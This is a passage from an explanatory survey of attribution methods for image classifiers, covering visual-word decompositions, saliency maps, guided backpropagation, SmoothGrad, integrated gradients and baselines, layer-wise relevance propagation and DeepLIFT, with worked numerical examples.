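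The slope also fails where the probability is at a maximum, such as at the centre of a cluster, where the slope can be zero for every feature even though the features determine the class. Second derivatives may then show which feature matters, but not whether raising or lowering it would change the class. If the probability is completely flat, second derivatives don't help either. Using the slopes of deep networks' class scores as explanations led to the gradient methods.

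### Bags of visual words

Around 2010, many of the best image classifiers used a bag of visual words. Software takes small patches from all over an image and describes each with a list of numbers, called a local feature. It compares these features with a vocabulary of typical patches, the visual words, and counts how often each word occurs. A support vector machine then classifies the image using the histogram of these counts. The histogram does not record where in the image each word occurred.

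These classifiers often used the histogram intersection kernel, which adds up the overlap between two histograms word by word. If x_d is the count of word d in the image and x_{i,d} its count in training image i, the score is

$$f(x) = b + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \sum_d \min(x_{i,d}, x_d) = b + \sum_d \Big[ \sum_i \alpha_i y_i \min(x_{i,d}, x_d) \Big].$$

The second form only reorders the sums. Each bracket now depends on the count of a single word, so the model is additive, like naive Bayes, although its kernel is not linear. ExplainD could have displayed the model's terms.

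For example, suppose a bus classifier compares every image with two training images. One is a bus image with five patches of wheel, no fur and a weight of +2. The other has one patch of wheel, four of fur and a weight of −2. The constant is 0. A new image with four patches of wheel and two of fur gets 2 × 4 − 2 × 1 = 6 for wheels and 2 × 0 − 2 × 2 = −4 for fur, a total of 2. The term for wheels follows a curve that stays at 0 up to one patch, rises to 8 at five patches and is flat after that.

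In *The Visual Extent of an Object*, Uijlings, Smeulders and Scha (2011) used this sum to trace a classifier's score back to the pixels, and noted that other additive kernels would also work. Their kernel let them explain the score exactly, and when they took a patch at every pixel, it performed about as well as the kernel usually chosen for accuracy. They used the pixel contributions to separate the evidence in an object from the evidence around it, and found that the surroundings helped significantly in recognising most classes.

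Liu and Wang (2012), in *What Has My Classifier Learned?*, also looked for the image regions critical to a bag-of-words classifier's decision. Their method was for linear classifiers that record only the strongest response to each visual word. They used the regions to find biases in image collections and to predict how a classifier would fail. Users could also remove unsuitable regions to improve the classifier.

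### From visual words to pixels

In 2015, Bach, Binder and colleagues, in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, brought such cases into one framework. They wanted shares of the score and not slopes. They call a kernel sum-decomposable if it is a sum of kernels that each use a single feature:

$$k(x_i, x) = \sum_d k^{(d)}(x_{i,d}, x_d).$$

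Both the linear kernel and the histogram intersection kernel have this property. Their method then goes backwards through the classifier in three steps.

The first step gives each visual word its term of the score. With V words in the vocabulary, Definition 1 is

$$R^{(3)}_d = \frac{b}{V} + \sum_i \alpha_i y_i\, k^{(d)}(x_{i,d}, x_d).$$

Each word also gets an equal share of the constant b, so the values add up to the whole score. In the bus example, where b is 0, wheels get 6 and fur gets −4.

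The second step divides each word's value among the local features in proportion to how much each contributed to the word's count. If m_d(l) is the contribution of local feature l to word d,

$$R^{(2)}_l = \sum_d R^{(3)}_d\, \frac{m_d(l)}{\sum_{l'} m_d(l')}.$$

The four wheel patches therefore get 1.5 each, and the two fur patches get −2 each. If a word does not occur in the image, its value is split equally among all the local features. This value may include part of the constant.

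In the third step, each local feature divides its value equally among the pixels of its patch, and each pixel adds up what it receives from all the patches that cover it:

$$R^{(1)}_q = \sum_{l \text{ covering } q} \frac{R^{(2)}_l}{\text{number of pixels in } l}.$$

If the patches are 8 by 8 pixels, a pixel in one wheel patch gets 1.5/64, or about 0.023. Where a wheel patch overlaps a fur patch, a pixel gets (1.5 − 2)/64, or about −0.008. A pixel can therefore have a nearly neutral colour even when there is strong evidence both for and against the class.

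The pixel values add up to the score exactly, but only the division among words follows from the classifier's formula. The equal shares within a word and within a patch are conventions. For instance, removing one wheel patch would lower the score by 2, although its share is 1.5. Because the description of a patch depends on all its pixels together, the heatmap cannot show which pixels mattered. In a test with polygons and circles, where patches were up to 36 pixels wide, Bach and colleagues found that the colours extended past the edges of the shapes.

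They also made heatmaps for classifiers trained on photographs from Pascal VOC 2009, a public image-recognition competition. Blue sky seemed to count as evidence for an aeroplane, while the plane's tail consistently counted against it. The cat classifier responded to fur but also to wood and plaster with a similar texture. The researchers inspected a few images by eye, so these observations suggest what to check in a classifier but don't show how often it makes such mistakes.

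A radial kernel is not sum-decomposable because it is a product of one factor per feature, so changing one visual word's count changes the effect of all the others. For such kernels, Bach and colleagues looked for a nearby point x′ where the score is 0, then multiplied the slope there by the difference between the image's histogram and x′. The results add up to the score only approximately, and they depend on which x′ the researcher picks. For deep networks, Bach and colleagues still passed the score backwards one layer at a time, but had to choose new rules for dividing it.

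## Gradient methods: from saliency maps to integrated gradients

Baehrens and colleagues had to approximate a support vector machine with another model to compute its slope. A deep network doesn't require this step, because backpropagation gives the slope of any class score with respect to each pixel. The simplest heatmap for a network shows these slopes. Later gradient methods change how the slopes pass through the network or average them over several images.

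### The saliency map

Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from the linear classifier, where the size of a weight shows how much its pixel matters. A network has no fixed weight for each pixel. But close to a particular image I₀, its score for class c is approximately linear, and the slopes act as the weights:

$$S_c(I) \approx w^T I + b, \qquad w = \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial I}\Big|_{I_0}.$$

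Their saliency map takes three steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose a class score, usually the highest.
2. Backpropagate from that score to the image, which gives three slopes per pixel, one for each colour.
3. Ignore the signs and keep the largest of the three, so that the pixel in row i and column j gets

$$M_{ij} = \max_{k} |w_{ijk}|,$$

where k is the colour channel.

For example, a pixel with slopes of 0.2, −0.7 and 0.1 gets 0.7. The map shows that the score is sensitive to this pixel, but not whether brightening or darkening it would raise the score.

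Simonyan and colleagues expected salient pixels to lie on the object, and tested this in the 2013 ImageNet competition for locating objects. Their network had learned only from image labels, not object locations. They used the most salient 5 per cent of pixels to sample the object's colours and the least salient 30 per cent to sample the background's. A segmentation program used these colours to outline the object. With five guesses per image, the method failed on 46.4 per cent of the test images. The winner, which had learned from marked object locations, failed on 29.9 per cent. The previous year's entry from Simonyan's group, which also used marked locations, had failed on 50.0 per cent.

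The slopes therefore contain information about where objects are, although the colour segmentation also helped to locate them. But the competition tested whether the map could be used to locate the object, and a network may also base its decision on the background.

### Deconvolution and guided backpropagation

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, wanted to see which pattern in an image activates a unit in the middle of a network. Their deconvnet sets all the other units in that layer to zero and works back to the pixels. It reverses each layer in three steps:

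- Unpooling reverses max-pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each small window. The deconvnet records where that value was, in what Zeiler and Fergus call a switch, and puts the value back there.
- Rectification sets negative values to zero.
- Filtering applies the layer's own filters, flipped vertically and horizontally.

These pictures helped them improve a network. The second layer showed artefacts because the first layer moved its filters across the image in steps of four pixels. They reduced the steps to two pixels and the filters from 11 to 7 pixels wide, and the network became more accurate. The deconvnet also showed that one feature map was responding to grass in the background, although the image patches that most activated it seemed to have little in common.

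Simonyan and colleagues showed that backpropagation does the same unpooling and filtering as the deconvnet. The two methods differ only at the ReLUs. Backpropagation lets a value through a ReLU if the unit's input was positive when the network processed the image, while the deconvnet lets a value through if the value itself is positive. *Striving for Simplicity* (Springenberg et al., 2014) introduced guided backpropagation, which requires both conditions.

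The table applies the three rules to four units:

| Input to the ReLU | Value coming back from the layer above | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 3 | −0.4 | −0.4 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| −2 | −0.3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The second unit is active and lowers the score, but only the gradient keeps this evidence against the class. The third unit is off, so a small change in its input would not affect the score, yet the deconvnet still passes 0.8 through it.

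Springenberg's network had no pooling layers and therefore no switches, so the deconvnet failed completely on it. When the researchers added max-pooling to the trained network, the deconvnet worked, but guided backpropagation gave cleaner pictures. Guided backpropagation worked equally well with and without the switches.

### Sharp pictures that hardly depend on the class

Guided backpropagation produces crisp outlines of eyes, fur and edges, while the gradient produces speckle. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the outlines are crisp because the method partly reconstructs the input image.

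They begin with a small convolutional network whose weights are random, so it has learned nothing. With enough filters, guided backpropagation through this network still gives approximately the original image. The reason is easiest to see for one patch:

1. A filter is active only if the sum of its weights times the patch's pixel values is positive. All the active filters therefore resemble the patch a little.
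2. Apart from this resemblance their weights are random, so the differences cancel out on average. The average active filter is a faint copy of the patch.
3. Guided backpropagation sets negative values from the layer above to zero. The filters then combine with positive weights only, and the copies add up.
4. Putting all the patches back in their places reconstructs the image.

In a random network, positive and negative weights are equally common, so the copies cancel in the true gradient and leave noise. The deconvnet also gives noise in this network because it includes inactive filters. But if the network has max-pooling, the switches mostly point to active units, so the deconvnet recovers the image too.

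The small size of the patches also matters, because a moderate number of random filters is enough to reproduce a small patch. Even with 70,000 hidden units, a network in which every unit takes the whole image as input gave a worse picture than a convolutional network with 64 filters.

Training changes which patches remain in the picture. The first layer of a trained network responds mainly to edges, so smooth areas disappear, and later layers remove more. The picture therefore shows which patterns pass through the network's convolutional layers, but these patterns are nearly the same for every class.

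Nie and colleagues tested this on VGG-16, a widely used image network. For 10,000 ImageNet photographs, they compared the maps for two randomly chosen classes. The gradient maps differed much more between the two classes than the maps from the deconvnet or guided backpropagation did. They also altered a photograph of a panda so slightly that it looked the same, but the network classified it as a busby, a tall fur hat. The gradient map changed greatly, while the other two barely changed.

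These experiments are stronger evidence about trained networks than the proof, which assumes random weights. They count heavily against using guided backpropagation to explain why a network chose one class over another. But they don't show that the gradient map is right, because gradient maps also differed greatly between classes in the random version of VGG-16, where they were only noise. Randomization tests later made this kind of comparison a standard check on heatmaps.

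### Gradient times input

In a linear classifier, a pixel's attribution is its weight times its value, so the obvious counterpart for a network is the gradient times the input.

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) observes that this product usually looks sharper than the gradient, but that some of the sharpness may come from the photograph. If the slope is 0.1 at every pixel, a white area with the value 255 gets 25.5 and a black area gets 0, so the heatmap shows an edge between them that the gradient doesn't have. Black pixels get 0 whatever their slope, so when a classifier recognises a black ball on a white background, the heatmap can't highlight the ball.

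The clarity of a saliency map also depends on how the gradients are displayed. For white digits on black, Smilkov and colleagues recommend keeping the sign of the gradient, since a positive gradient on a digit's stroke is evidence for the class. For photographs, they found that ignoring the sign gave clearer maps, possibly because the sign depends on the object's surroundings. A dark ball on a bright background has negative gradients, while a white ball on a dark background has positive ones. They also cap values at the 99th percentile, because otherwise a few extreme pixels can set the colour scale and leave the rest of the map almost black.

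### SmoothGrad

Gradient maps of photographs are speckled, with bright pixels in places that look irrelevant. The network may actually rely on those scattered pixels, or the gradient at that exact image may not be typical of the gradients at nearby images.

Smilkov and colleagues found some evidence for the second explanation. They gradually added noise to a photograph, too weak for a person to see, and measured the slopes for one pixel along the way. The slopes fluctuated sharply, even though the network classified every version correctly. Training rewards correct labels and does not specifically encourage steady slopes.

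Their method, SmoothGrad, adds random noise to the image n times and averages the resulting maps:

$$\hat{M}_c(x) = \frac{1}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{n} M_c(x + \varepsilon_i), \qquad \varepsilon_i \sim \mathcal{N}(0, \sigma^2).$$

*SmoothGrad: removing noise by adding noise* recommends a noise level σ of 10 to 20 per cent of the range between the image's lowest and highest pixel values. In an 8-bit image that uses the full range, this is about 25 to 50 brightness levels, so the noise is clearly visible. Using more than 50 noisy copies made little further difference.

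The average gradient over the noisy copies equals the gradient of the average score over those copies. Before any step that removes signs, SmoothGrad therefore estimates the gradient of a blurred version of the network's score. It explains the original network only to the extent that the blurred score behaves like the original.

In a random sample of 200 images, Smilkov and colleagues found SmoothGrad's maps consistently more coherent than plain gradients. Guided backpropagation gave the sharpest maps but tended to fail on uniform backgrounds, where SmoothGrad helped most. The researchers judged the maps by eye because there was no correct heatmap to compare them with. A coherent map may simply match what people expect. Bau also warns against trusting fine detail. Dark pixels between bright ones probably belong to the same shape and probably matter too.

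Some of the noisy copies contain pixel values that no image can have. A completely black pixel, for instance, falls below 0 in half of the copies. *AdaptGrad* (2024) argues that these samples add extra noise to the heatmap, and puts the proportion of this noise at up to 12.62 per cent. It proposes adapting the sampling to each pixel's valid range. *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks* (2024) discusses NoiseGrad, which adds noise to the network's weights instead of the image, and FusionGrad, which adds it to both.

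### Integrated gradients

Averaging over nearby images does little to fix saturation. In the earlier example, f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), the output rises from 0 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 1, then stays flat. At x = 2, the gradient and gradient times input are therefore both 0. If SmoothGrad uses σ = 0.4, which is 20 per cent of the distance from 0 to 2, only about 0.6 per cent of the noisy copies fall below 1, where the slope is 1. The average gradient would be about 0.006.

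Sundararajan and colleagues instead collect the slopes over the whole way from a baseline x′ to the image x. They take the straight path x′ + α(x − x′), with α going from 0 to 1. If the baseline is black, this path is the same photograph at gradually increasing brightness. The integrated gradient of pixel i is the distance the pixel travels multiplied by its average slope on the way:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha.$$

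In the example, the input increases from 0 to 2. The slope is 1 for the first half of the path and 0 for the second, so the average slope is 0.5. The attribution is 2 × 0.5 = 1, which equals the rise in the output.

Integrated gradients always add up in this way. To prove it, let g(α) be the score at point α on the path. By the chain rule, g changes at the rate

$$g'(\alpha) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}.$$

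Integrating the left side from 0 to 1 gives g(1) − g(0), which is S(x) − S(x′). Integrating the right side gives the sum of the integrated gradients, so this sum equals S(x) − S(x′), which is the completeness property.

The proof requires the slopes to exist along almost all of the path. A ReLU has no slope at its kink, but this causes no problem if the path crosses kinks only at isolated points. *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (Lundstrom and Razaviyayn, 2025) gives an example where the requirement fails. If the score is the larger of two inputs and both go from 0 to 1, the inputs are equal along the whole path, so the slopes do not exist anywhere on it.

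Software replaces the integral with a sum over m equal steps:

$$\text{IG}_i(x) \approx (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial S\big(x' + \tfrac{k}{m}(x - x')\big)}{\partial x_i}.$$

Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps are usually enough to approximate the integral to within 5 per cent. Completeness provides a way to check the approximation. In the example, 9 of 20 steps fall below x = 1 (counting the slope at the kink as 0), so the sum gives 2 × 9/20 = 0.9. This is 0.1 short of the 1 that completeness requires, so more steps are needed, and 300 steps give 0.993.

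Integrated gradients and gradient times input give the same result when the path starts from a zero image and the network consists only of weighted sums, ReLUs and pooling, with no added constants. In such a network, doubling every pixel value doubles the score, so the slopes stay the same along the path and averaging them changes nothing. Most networks do have added constants, which allow saturation of the kind in the example.

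Sundararajan and colleagues compared the two methods on photographs and concluded that integrated gradients better reflected the distinctive features of each image. They also applied their method to a network that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. The attributions concentrated on a few spots that seemed to be lesions. They were positive around the edges and negative inside, which suggests the network responds to the boundaries. These are selected examples, but a doctor can at least compare the highlighted spots with visible lesions.

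### Axioms for path methods

Many other attributions also satisfy completeness, including any that follow a curved path from the baseline to the image. Sundararajan and colleagues doubted that experiments could settle which was best. If a heatmap looks wrong, the fault may lie with the network or with the method. They therefore listed properties, called axioms, that a good method should have. Besides completeness, these are the main ones:

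- Implementation invariance requires that two networks with the same output for every input get the same attributions, however they compute the output. Gradients have this property, but some methods that pass the score back through the layers, such as DeepLIFT, do not.
- Dummy requires an attribution of 0 for an input that never affects the score.
- Linearity applies when a score is a weighted sum of two other scores. Its attributions must then be the same weighted sum of theirs.
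- Symmetry applies when swapping two inputs never changes the score. If the two have equal values in the image and equal values in the baseline, they must get equal attributions.

In 2017 they claimed that only path methods satisfy completeness and the first three axioms in the list, and that the straight path is the only one that also satisfies symmetry. Both claims were too strong. The first relied on a theorem from economics about sharing a project's cost among its participants. Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) showed in *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* that the theorem does not apply to neural networks without an extra axiom. Lerma and Lucas had found counterexamples to the second claim in 2021. A path can be straight whenever two inputs start and end at the same values, as symmetry requires, and curve otherwise.

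The extra axiom, non-decreasing positivity, requires that no attribution be negative if the score never falls as any input moves from its baseline value towards its value in the image. Any method that satisfies this axiom along with completeness, linearity and dummy is an average over monotone paths, on which no input reverses direction. These axioms still allow many methods, including Shapley values.

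Lundstrom and Razaviyayn give several sets of axioms that single out the straight path. One set starts from monotone paths and requires both symmetry and attributions that don't depend on the units of the input. For example, converting a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius in both the input and the baseline, and adjusting the model to match, must leave the attributions unchanged. The rule about units forces the path to have the same shape for every image and baseline, which rules out paths that curve only in some cases.

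Another set of axioms combines completeness, linearity and dummy with a rule about slopes. If one input's slope is never greater than another's anywhere between the baseline and the image, the first input's attribution per unit of change must not be greater than the second's. For smooth functions, only integrated gradients satisfies all four axioms.

Whether these axioms are desirable depends on how credit should be shared when inputs interact. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn consider the score x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. With a baseline of 0 and both inputs at 2, the score is 2¹⁰¹. Integrated gradients assign 100/101 of it to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, in proportion to how many times each appears in the product. Shapley values assign half to each, because the score is 0 if either input is 0. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn find the first division fairer, but they think a single best method is unlikely to exist.

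Sundararajan and colleagues give a similar example, in which the score is the smaller of two inputs. When the inputs go from 0 to 1 and from 0 to 3, integrated gradients give all the credit to the first, and Shapley values again split it equally. The researchers call the preference for either answer somewhat subjective. The axioms can therefore make a choice of method explicit, but they can't show that a heatmap is useful. They also don't determine which baseline to use.

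### Black pixels and the choice of baseline

Each integrated gradient contains the factor xᵢ − x′ᵢ. With a black baseline this factor is 0 for every black pixel, so a black ball on a white background again gets no attribution. Completeness still requires the attributions to add up to the full difference in score, so the white background gets all of it. A white baseline would reverse the problem, and any single-colour baseline gives zero attribution to pixels of that colour.

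Choosing a different monotone path can't fix this. If a pixel has the same value in the baseline and the image, its value stays constant along any such path, so it gets zero attribution. The problem therefore affects every single-baseline method that satisfies completeness, linearity, dummy and non-decreasing positivity.

Zero correctly measures the ball's contribution to the change from a black image, since the ball's pixels did not change. Explaining why the network classified the image as a ball requires a different comparison.

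Sundararajan and colleagues say a baseline should have a score near zero and contain no visible signal. Someone could imperceptibly alter a photograph of a microscope until its elephant score was zero, but if that photograph were the baseline, a heatmap for an elephant could contain traces of the microscope. Random noise is another possible baseline, though they thought a black image might show edges more cleanly.

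Erion and colleagues (2021) replaced the single baseline with many, in a method called expected gradients. It draws baselines at random, usually from the training images, and averages the integrated gradients:

$$\text{EG}_i(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x' \sim D,\; \alpha \sim U(0,1)} \left[ (x_i - x'_i)\, \frac{\partial S(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i} \right].$$

Here D is the collection of baselines, and α is a random point on the path. The attributions now sum to the image's score minus the average score of the baselines. Each gradient calculation can use a new baseline and a new α, so the method doesn't have to use more calculations than ordinary integrated gradients.

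In a linear classifier, a black pixel with weight 2 now gets 2 × (0 − 128) = −256 instead of 0 if that pixel's average value in the baselines is 128. However, a pixel whose value equals its baseline average now gets 0. In a non-linear network, such a pixel can still get a nonzero attribution, because the contributions from different baselines need not cancel. The meaning of the heatmap also changes, because it now compares the image with typical images instead of an empty one.

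The baseline can also be a blurred copy of the same image, which keeps the approximate colours but removes the detail, so the attributions go to edges and textures. A black pixel in a striped pattern becomes grey in the baseline and can receive credit. Unless the blur is very wide, the middle of a large black ball stays black, so the heatmap would show the ball's outline but leave its centre empty.

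The number that represents black can affect the attribution. *Saliency Maps* describes an experiment by Kindermans and colleagues (2019), who added the same constant to every image and adjusted the first layer of a second network to cancel it. The two networks made the same predictions and had the same gradients, but some attributions changed. For example, if the constant is 100 and a pixel has weight 2, a black pixel enters the second network as 100, and gradient times input gives it 200 instead of 0. Integrated gradients also give it 200 if the baseline stays at 0, but give it 0 if the baseline moves to 100. The rule about units that helps single out the straight path therefore also means that a baseline should represent the same picture in both networks.

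### Other paths

Some of the speckle in integrated gradients comes from places along the path where the slopes are steep and erratic. Guided integrated gradients (Guided IG) avoids these places where it can by choosing the path as it goes. At each step, it moves the pixels to which the score is currently least sensitive. This addresses the noise but not the problem of the black ball, because a pixel that already has its final value still doesn't move. Guided IG is also not linear, because its path depends on the score. When two scores are added, the path for the sum can differ from the path for each of them.

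Xu and colleagues (2020) proposed a path that starts from a strongly blurred version of the image and gradually sharpens it. On this path, a pixel can become brighter and then darker again. A black pixel in a bright area starts grey and darkens as the image sharpens, so it can receive an attribution.

In *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, Sarpong and Commey (2026) treat the baseline and the path as two of the choices that define what an attribution means. They argue that every attribution method relies on assumptions and that researchers should report these choices with every heatmap.

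### What all the class scores have in common

Srinivas and Fleuret pointed out a problem that no choice of path solves. If the same function h(x) is added to every class score, the probabilities stay the same:

$$\frac{e^{S_c(x) + h(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x) + h(x)}} = \frac{e^{h(x)}\, e^{S_c(x)}}{e^{h(x)} \sum_k e^{S_k(x)}} = \frac{e^{S_c(x)}}{\sum_k e^{S_k(x)}}.$$

The gradients do change, because h adds its own gradient to that of every class score. Suppose h is five times the brightness of the top left pixel, with black as 0 and white as 1. If that pixel is white, class scores of 2, 1 and 0 become 7, 6 and 5, and the probabilities are still about 67, 24 and 9 per cent. But the gradient of every class score at that pixel is now 5 higher, so the saliency map of every class could highlight a corner that has no effect on the probabilities.

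Training usually compares only the probabilities with the correct labels, so it does little to keep such a shared function out of a network. Integrated gradients include it too, because by linearity the attributions of S + h are those of S plus those of h. They still satisfy completeness, since h is part of the score they add up to. Implementation invariance doesn't prevent this either, because the two networks have equal probabilities but different class scores.

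Explaining the probability would remove the shared function, but it would again mix evidence for a class with evidence against its rivals. Simonyan and colleagues had chosen the class score over the probability for this reason when generating images that maximise a class. Another solution is to explain the difference between two class scores, such as "cat" minus "dog". The shared function cancels, and the heatmap shows the evidence for one class over the other.

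## Passing the score back through the layers: LRP and DeepLIFT

Each unit in a deep network begins by adding up weighted inputs, although the network as a whole is not an additive model. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which Bach and colleagues introduced together with their method for visual words, treats every unit as a small additive model. It divides the class score among the units of the last hidden layer, then divides each unit's share among that unit's inputs, and continues down to the pixels. The share that a unit or pixel receives is called its relevance.

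### The basic rule

When a network classifies an image, unit i sends aᵢwᵢⱼ to unit j, where aᵢ is the output of unit i and wᵢⱼ is the weight of the connection. Unit j adds up these contributions and a constant bⱼ, called the bias, to get zⱼ. The basic LRP rule sends relevance back in the same proportions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j, \qquad z_j = \sum_i a_i w_{ij} + b_j.$$

If there are no biases, the shares that a unit passes back add up to its own relevance. The total therefore stays the same from layer to layer, and the pixels' relevance adds up to the class score. Bach and colleagues call this conservation.

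For example, take a network with inputs x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, no biases and two hidden units:

$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(2x_1 - x_2) = 3, \quad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(-x_1 + 3x_2) = 1, \quad S = 2h_1 - 3h_2 = 3.$$

LRP goes back through it like this:

1. The score of 3 is the sum of 6 from h₁ and −3 from h₂, so these are their relevances.
2. h₁ had received 4 from x₁ and −1 from x₂, a total of 3. It passes 6 × 4/3 = 8 to x₁ and 6 × (−1/3) = −2 to x₂.
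3. h₂ had received −2 from x₁ and 3 from x₂, a total of 1. It passes −3 × (−2) = 6 to x₁ and −3 × 3 = −9 to x₂.
4. x₁ ends up with 14 and x₂ with −11, which add up to the score of 3.

Part of the relevance of x₁ comes from holding down h₂, a unit that counts against the class.

Other rules also satisfy conservation. Bach and colleagues point out that one could divide a score in proportion to the absolute size of each contribution. The hidden units would then get 2 and 1 instead of 6 and −3. These numbers also add up to 3, but they make h₂ look like evidence for the class.

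Because relevance adds up, it makes sense to sum it over a region. Samek and colleagues compared the relevance inside and outside the boxes people drew around objects. For aeroplanes and sheep, most of the relevance lay inside the box, while for chairs and sofas the surroundings mattered much more.

### Where the bias's share goes

Suppose h₁ has a bias of −1. Its output falls to 2 and the score to 1, so h₁ has a relevance of 4. The basic rule passes 4 × 4/2 = 8 to x₁ and 4 × (−1/2) = −2 to x₂. The remaining −2 is assigned to the bias and doesn't reach any pixel. The inputs still get totals of 14 and −11, which add up to 3 although the score is now 1.

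One solution is to spread the missing −2 equally over the unit's inputs, which gives 13 and −12. Another is to leave the bias out of zⱼ, so that h₁ divides its whole relevance between its inputs in the ratio 4 to −1, which gives 11.33 and −10.33. Both versions add up to the score, so to interpret the numbers, a reader has to know which one the software uses.

### The same result as gradient times input

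In a ReLU network, the basic rule gives exactly the gradient times the input. To see why, let gⱼ be the slope of the score with respect to the output of unit j, and suppose that Rⱼ = aⱼgⱼ. This is true at the top, where the relevance is the score itself and the slope is 1. One layer further down, the rule gives

$$R_i = \sum_j \frac{a_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, a_j g_j = a_i \sum_j w_{ij}\, \frac{a_j}{z_j}\, g_j.$$

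For a ReLU, aⱼ/zⱼ is 1 if the unit is on and 0 if it is off, which is also the slope of the ReLU. The last sum is therefore the chain rule for the slope with respect to aᵢ, so Rᵢ = aᵢgᵢ. Repeating the step extends this result to the pixels. In the example, the slopes are 7 and −11, and multiplying them by the inputs 2 and 1 gives 14 and −11 again.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues made this argument in *Not Just a Black Box* (2016), and Ancona and colleagues proved it a year later. *Understanding and Unifying Fourteen Attribution Methods with Taylor Interactions* (2023) confirmed it by experiment. Sarpong and Commey state the equality only for networks without biases, but the proof also works with biases, as long as zⱼ includes them. Without biases, integrated gradients and DeepLIFT with a zero baseline also give the same attributions.

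The basic rule therefore has the same weaknesses as gradient times input, including the speckle and the zero relevance of black pixels. In ReLU networks, LRP's other rules set it apart from gradient times input.

### The epsilon, gamma and alpha-beta rules

When a unit's contributions nearly cancel, zⱼ is small and the shares become much larger than the relevance being divided. In the example, h₂'s relevance of −3 was split into shares of 6 and −9. With a sigmoid activation function, which returns 0.5 for a sum of 0, the shares can grow without limit. Ancona and colleagues found that this concentrates the attributions on a few features.

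The epsilon rule adds a small number ε to zⱼ if zⱼ is positive and subtracts it if zⱼ is negative, so the denominator can't reach zero. But ε also absorbs some relevance, mostly from units whose zⱼ is close to zero. If ε is very large, almost no relevance reaches the pixels.

The gamma rule gives positive weights more influence. It replaces each weight w with w + γ max(w, 0) in both the numerator and the denominator. Positive and negative contributions then cancel less, which makes heatmaps less noisy. Zimmermann and Loho credit this rule to Montavon and colleagues in *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026).

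The alpha-beta rule divides relevance separately among the positive and the negative contributions:

$$R_i = \sum_j \left( \alpha\, \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^+}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^+} - \beta\, \frac{(a_i w_{ij})^-}{\sum_k (a_k w_{kj})^-} \right) R_j, \qquad \alpha - \beta = 1.$$

Here the signs + and − mark the sizes of the positive and negative contributions. Any bias is added to the sum that matches its sign. No input can now receive more than α times a unit's relevance, even when the contributions nearly cancel. Samek and colleagues found that α = 2 and β = 1 gave sharp heatmaps that still showed evidence against the class. With these values, the rule conserves relevance only at units that have both positive and negative contributions. A unit with only positive contributions would pass back twice its relevance.

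These are the results for the network without biases:

| Rule | x₁ | x₂ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | 14 | −11 | 3 |
| Epsilon, ε = 1 | 6.75 | −4.5 | 2.25 |
| Gamma, γ = 1 | 5.07 | −2.07 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 2, β = 1 | 15 | −12 | 3 |
| Alpha-beta, α = 1, β = 0 | 3 | 0 | 3 |

All five rules explain the same score of the same network. The last rule ignores all negative contributions, so x₂ gets zero attribution, although raising it would lower the score faster than raising any other input.

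### Deep Taylor decomposition

Montavon and colleagues justified the last rule in the table with a method called deep Taylor decomposition. As Samek and colleagues summarise it, the method assumes that a unit's relevance is its output times a positive constant. It then looks for a nearby reference point where the unit's output just reaches zero, and approximates the unit's relevance as the slope at that point multiplied by the distance to it.

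The result depends on how the method finds the reference point. For the rule with α = 1 and β = 0, the method shrinks all positively contributing inputs by the same proportion until the unit switches off. In the example, h₁ = ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) switches off when x₁ shrinks from 2 to 0.5. Multiplying the slope of 2 by the change of 1.5 gives 3, the unit's whole output. So x₁ gets all the relevance, and x₂ gets none because it did not change.

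For lower layers, the argument holds only if the "constant" stays approximately the same when a unit's inputs change. Samek and colleagues argue that it does, because it depends on any one input only through sums over many units. But the derivation doesn't show that shrinking only the positive inputs is the right comparison, and a different reference point would lead to a different rule.

### DeepLIFT

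*Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) presents DeepLIFT, which explicitly compares the image with a baseline that the user chooses. DeepLIFT runs the network on both and records how much every unit's value differs between them. It then explains the difference in the score by the differences in the inputs.

The calculation uses multipliers, which are slopes over a finite distance. The multiplier from one value to another is the contribution of the first value's difference, divided by that difference. For a weighted sum, the multiplier is the weight. For an activation function f that goes from f(z′) on the baseline to f(z) on the image, the Rescale rule uses

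$$m = \frac{f(z) - f(z')}{z - z'}.$$

DeepLIFT combines multipliers the way the chain rule combines slopes, multiplying them along each route through the network and adding the products. A pixel's attribution is its combined multiplier times its difference from the baseline, and one backward pass is enough to compute the attributions.

For the saturated function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x), DeepLIFT gives a nonzero attribution at x = 2, where the gradient is zero. As x goes from 0 to 2, the input to the ReLU goes from 1 to −1 and its output from 1 to 0. The ReLU's multiplier is therefore (−1)/(−2) = 0.5, and the attribution of x is 0.5 × 2 = 1. This equals the full rise in f, which integrated gradients also recovered, but with hundreds of steps.

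In the network where h₁ has a bias of −1, DeepLIFT with a zero baseline gives 11.33 and −10.33. LRP gave the same numbers when the bias was left out of zⱼ. The bias gets no share in DeepLIFT because it is the same for the image and the baseline.

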